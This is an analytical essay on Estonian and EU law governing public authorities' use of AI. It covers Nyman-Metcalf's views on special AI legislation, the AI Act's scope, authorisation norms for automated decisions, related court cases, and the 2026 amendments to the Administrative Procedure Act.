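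## Does she think AI needs a law of its own?

By 2026 Nyman-Metcalf saw a useful role for laws specifically on artificial intelligence, although she generally wants few special laws. In 2019, researchers at her university had advised the Estonian government against passing such a law. For AI in public administration, however, she still relies mostly on ordinary statutes, and she has doubts about how long that will work.

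### From the 2019 study to the AI Act

In March 2018 the Estonian government set up an expert group to prepare the country for AI, and it commissioned a study from TalTech on what the law would need. Nyman-Metcalf (2026) summarises the result in *Estonia*, a chapter for the *Italian Journal of Public Law*. Kerikmäe and his co-authors advised in 2019 against a single, comprehensive AI law because the issues were too disparate and, in many cases, the technology was not developed enough to regulate meaningfully.

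It is unclear whether she worked on the study. She cites it under Kerikmäe's name and doesn't mention working on it herself. But the two were writing together on the subject at the time. In May 2019 the public broadcaster ERR published their *krattide õiguskuulekusest*, on how law-abiding "kratts" are. Estonians call AI *kratt* after a creature from folklore that could help people but needed watching.

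Nyman-Metcalf and Kerikmäe published a longer article, *Machines are taking over*, two years later, in 2021. It covers liability, legal procedure and whether using AI is always appropriate. According to TalTech, it drew on the university group's work on the legal part of Estonia's AI strategy. *Machines are taking over* argues that some statutes apply to AI quite easily while others may require innovative thinking, which is close to Nyman-Metcalf's usual advice to interpret first and legislate later.

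The Estonian government continued to consider a general AI law after the 2019 study. It dropped the idea in 2021, when the European Commission announced plans for an AI regulation, and worked on the European text instead. So Estonia has no general AI law of its own partly because of technology neutrality and partly because it expected one from the EU.

In her 2026 essay, Nyman Metcalf still calls the technology "disparate and rapidly developing", so the reasons from 2019 still largely apply. But so many people and organisations now use AI, she writes, that regulation is meaningful even though it remains difficult. She takes the early changes to the AI Act as a sign of that difficulty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026.

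She gives the Act modest praise for creating systems and institutions that can assess risks, but says little about whether its particular rules are good.

Widespread use is a weak reason for a special law, since electronic documents are widespread too and she wants general law to cover them. A better reason, found elsewhere in the essay, is that people decide how to use most technologies, but AI's autonomy may mean that no human decides how it is used. Her own test allows a new rule when the old ones leave out something important, and rules written for officials who make up their own minds leave out this possibility.

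### Is the AI Act technology-neutral?

Most duties in the AI Act depend on what people use a system for, even though the Act is named after a technology. In *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026), an opinion on a draft Estonian law, the University of Tartu's law faculty explains how this affects public authorities. Systems that significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights will generally count as high-risk. They need documented risk management, and a human must be able to check, correct or cancel their output.

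The Act is less neutral about which systems it covers. Its definition requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Suppose two towns allocate school places by computer. One uses a formula written by its officials, and the other uses a model trained on past allocations. A child who doesn't get into the nearest school loses the same thing in both towns, but only the second town must meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

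This is hard to justify if law should regulate effects. It makes more sense if the risk is that nobody can tell the parents why their child lost out, since officials can read the formula but may not be able to read the model. Even then, the distinction is imprecise, because some trained models are easy to read and some hand-written programs are hard to read.

Wrigley's objection, that drafters think in terms of the technology they know, also applies here. The Commission's 2021 proposal assigned duties mainly by intended purpose. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose, so the legislators had to add some during the negotiations. This is awkward for Nyman-Metcalf because she recommends regulating by use.

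### Existential warnings and "de-inventing" AI

She writes that scepticism about new technology often came from people who didn't understand it, and that explaining it helped. She concedes that AI is different because experts are also giving warnings. She quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, who says we have no idea whether we can stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than ourselves.

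She nevertheless rejects the idea of "de-inventing" AI. People made similar proposals about cars and nuclear weapons, and she thinks those debates showed that the idea was futile. If some states gave AI up, other states or private groups could carry on in secret, which would be more dangerous. She also worries that debates about doomsday distract from more immediate threats to the rule of law and fundamental rights.

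This is a reasonable argument against trying to abolish AI, but it has little bearing on narrower limits. Nobody has de-invented nuclear weapons, yet states have agreed on treaties against testing and spreading them. She seems to accept narrower limits, since she suggests that in certain cases people may have to decide not to use an available technology. But she proposes nothing specific for the danger Hinton describes. Her essay is mostly about authorities that use AI, while the passage she quotes is about the companies that build it.

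### Authorisation norms

Estonian authorities have been able to automate decisions without an AI law because provisions in sectoral laws, called authorisation norms, allow named authorities to do so. Nyman-Metcalf gives the Unemployment Insurance Fund as an example. In 2019 parliament amended the Unemployment Insurance Act to let the Fund issue decisions without direct human intervention when the circumstances and content of the decision make this feasible. The Fund began granting benefits automatically in October 2019 and rejecting applications automatically in February 2023. Its automated decisions include instructions for contesting them.

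Other laws follow the same pattern. The Code of Civil Procedure allows an information system to issue unsigned orders for payment if it can verify the conditions automatically. A finance ministry decree lists the decisions that the Tax and Customs Board issues automatically, such as removing a business from the VAT register. Citing her 2021 article with Kerikmäe, Nyman-Metcalf points out that such provisions mention the absence of human intervention but not AI or any other type of technology.

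They therefore treat all kinds of software alike, but distinguish software from an official. European law makes it difficult to avoid that distinction. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal effects for them. A state that wants an exception for its authorities has to allow it by law and provide safeguards. She says Estonia added the Fund's provision to comply with the Regulation.

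Being neutral between kinds of software also has a drawback. The Fund's provision covers a program that adds up months of contributions, but its wording could also cover a model that estimates whether an applicant is telling the truth. The Fund could replace the program with the model without asking parliament, although data protection law and the AI Act would still apply.

Ivo Pilving, who chairs the administrative law chamber of Estonia's Supreme Court, wants more control than this. In his slides *Kratid võimu juures*, Pilving (2023) argues that Estonia needs a law on the state's use of AI. He would require someone at ministerial level or above to authorise each system, and a specific statutory basis for any system that seriously interferes with people's rights. Someone with political responsibility would then at least notice when the technology changed.

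### The court cases

Several Estonians have gone to court over forestry decisions that they believed AI had made. They argued that the constitution gave no clear basis for using AI and that AI could not exercise discretion, the power to choose between lawful outcomes. The environmental authority replied that it had not used AI. It said that its system was semi-automatic and that officials had set clear criteria for it and controlled the results.

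In December 2022 the Tallinn Administrative Court found that the claimants had enough protection. The authority could move a case from the simplified procedure to the full one, which includes a human, whenever some parameters were unclear, whether or not it had automated the decision. The case is weaker support for Nyman-Metcalf than it looks, because the court heard that no AI was involved and so didn't have to decide whether AI may exercise discretion.

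The same court's July 2023 decision on school places is more useful to her. The court reasoned that somebody orders an IT system and sets its parameters. If that person describes the task wrongly, relies on wrong facts or ignores a legal requirement, the result will be wrong, and the authority has to correct it.

In her essay she concludes from cases in Estonia and elsewhere that, as a general principle, the administration remains responsible for its decisions, whatever technology it uses. In these cases a human had often made the final, discretionary decision. Even where a system had decided on its own, the courts asked how people had used it and what prompts and data they had given it.

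Because no statute defined AI, at least one court had to find its own definition. In another case from December 2022, the Tallinn Administrative Court used one from a 2009 dictionary of Estonian, which included a computer's ability to mimic human mental activity. This may have done no harm in that case, but an authority could hardly use such a definition to work out in advance which of its systems count as AI.

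### When officials can't explain the output

The reasoning in the school case works well when somebody has made a mistake in the instructions. But a model trained on thousands of past decisions can produce a wrong result even if nobody gave it a wrong instruction. Nyman Metcalf calls it reasonable that the administration stays responsible, but she doubts that this principle is future-proof, because officials may know less and less about how a system reached its decision. An authority could then be responsible for something it cannot affect.

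An authority can still pay for the damage in such a case, since liability doesn't require anybody to understand what went wrong. Estonia may have to adjust its State Liability Act, because one section refers to damage caused by a natural person. According to Tartu Ülikool, Pilving has suggested adding that anything the state does through an information system counts as its own act. Explaining the decision is harder, because nobody knows the reason for it and amending the law can't change that.

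She thinks it matters a great deal that authorities give reasons for their decisions, even if this seems insignificant compared with the end of the world. People who know the reasons for a decision can challenge it in court. An official who has to explain a decision will also find it harder to hide discrimination, corruption or nepotism.

Nyman-Metcalf writes in her chapter that all the safeguards in the Administrative Procedure Act apply equally to automated decisions. The Act already requires authorities to give reasons when they refuse somebody a benefit. Her neutral approach therefore implies, though she doesn't spell it out, that an authority breaks existing law if it can't explain a refusal, whether a model or an official made the decision. This could keep opaque models out of many decisions without any rule on AI, but only if the courts insist on real reasons.

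People also need to know what data a system has used. She writes in her chapter that the data tracker on the state portal logs every access, including automated access, but this overstates its coverage. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that agencies take part voluntarily and that the tracker covers only 22 databases. The government has approved a bill that would extend it to about 300, including police databases.

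Some people have proposed giving AI legal personality, so that the system would be responsible. Nyman-Metcalf finds it difficult to see how this would help unless the AI can answer in court and compensate for the damage. Pilving also rejects treating AI as a person. They are surely right in the case of public authorities, since legal personality would let an authority pass its liability to something that has no money.

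Estonia is instead trying to tie software more closely to people. In November 2026 the cabinet approved a bill that would let people register an "agent code" for an AI agent, a program that can do tasks such as buying a plane ticket on its own. The code would link the agent to the person it acts for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports warnings that the plan could create security risks and miss its goals. The government has narrowed the plan so that at first only individuals could register an agent, and only one each. According to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), the new provisions would go into the Public Information Act. This would put a rule on one technology inside a general statute, much as Estonia has done with databases.

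### The new rules on automated decisions

Nyman-Metcalf's chapter mentions plans to add general rules on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act. Parliament passed those rules on 17 June 2026, by 46 votes to 7 with 2 abstentions, according to Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026).

The justice ministry wanted a clear and technology-neutral framework. Its early draft let an authority automate any decision it had the power to make, including discretionary ones. The ministry argued that software can exercise discretion if officials standardise the considerations in advance. For example, a system could decide whether to charge interest on a late tax payment based on how late it was and how often the taxpayer had paid late before. The ministry added that human officials also make mistakes and fail to give reasons.

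The University of Tartu objected that an official's decision and a system's decision differ in nature, because an official weighs the individual case, whereas a system sorts it into categories fixed beforehand. It added that a biased system repeats its error in every similar case. The point about repeated errors is good, but the claim about a difference in nature is too broad. It covers simple formulas as well as trained models, and a formula is often easier to follow than an official's reasoning.

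The faculty also cites SyRI, a system Dutch authorities used to combine data and look for possible benefit and tax fraud. In February 2020 the Hague District Court held that SyRI violated the right to private life. People could not find out which risk indicators it used, and the law gave the state too much freedom to link data. But SyRI had a legal basis, so the case also shows that specific legislation protects people poorly if its terms are too broad.

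By the time the bill reached parliament's Constitutional Committee, it required a special law before authorities could automate decisions that involved either discretion or an undefined legal concept, such as "good reason". The committee's minutes of 4 June, published by the Riigikogu (2026), show that the ministry now found this too restrictive, because undefined concepts could block automation even where it was possible. The committee kept the requirement only for decisions involving discretion. The Isamaa party wanted to ban automation in both situations and lost by six votes to one.

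The committee also required most automated decisions to carry an electronic stamp, as the Supreme Court's administrative law chamber had requested. The stamp shows which authority issued a document and helps reveal changes to it. The ministry would have preferred to rely on the existing general rule about stamps.

The result is close to what Nyman-Metcalf recommends. The rule is in a general statute, refers to the absence of human intervention rather than to AI, and treats discretion as a special case. She is somewhat more cautious about discretion than parliament was. She suggests that AI cannot make discretionary decisions today, though she wonders whether anyone can prevent it indefinitely. Parliament has left the matter to future sectoral laws, each of which could allow AI to make such decisions.

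The limit may also be in the wrong place. Suppose a statute says that an office must refuse a benefit to anyone who left a job without good reason. The office has no discretion, since it must refuse once it finds the reason inadequate. But deciding whether looking after a sick parent is a good reason takes a lot of judgment, and the new rule lets a system decide this without a special law. Nyman-Metcalf's definition of discretion, as the need to choose between possible outcomes, would also allow this. The applicant has a right to contact an official and to be heard, but as Tartu Ülikool pointed out about the earlier draft, human review on request helps only people who understand a decision well enough to challenge it.
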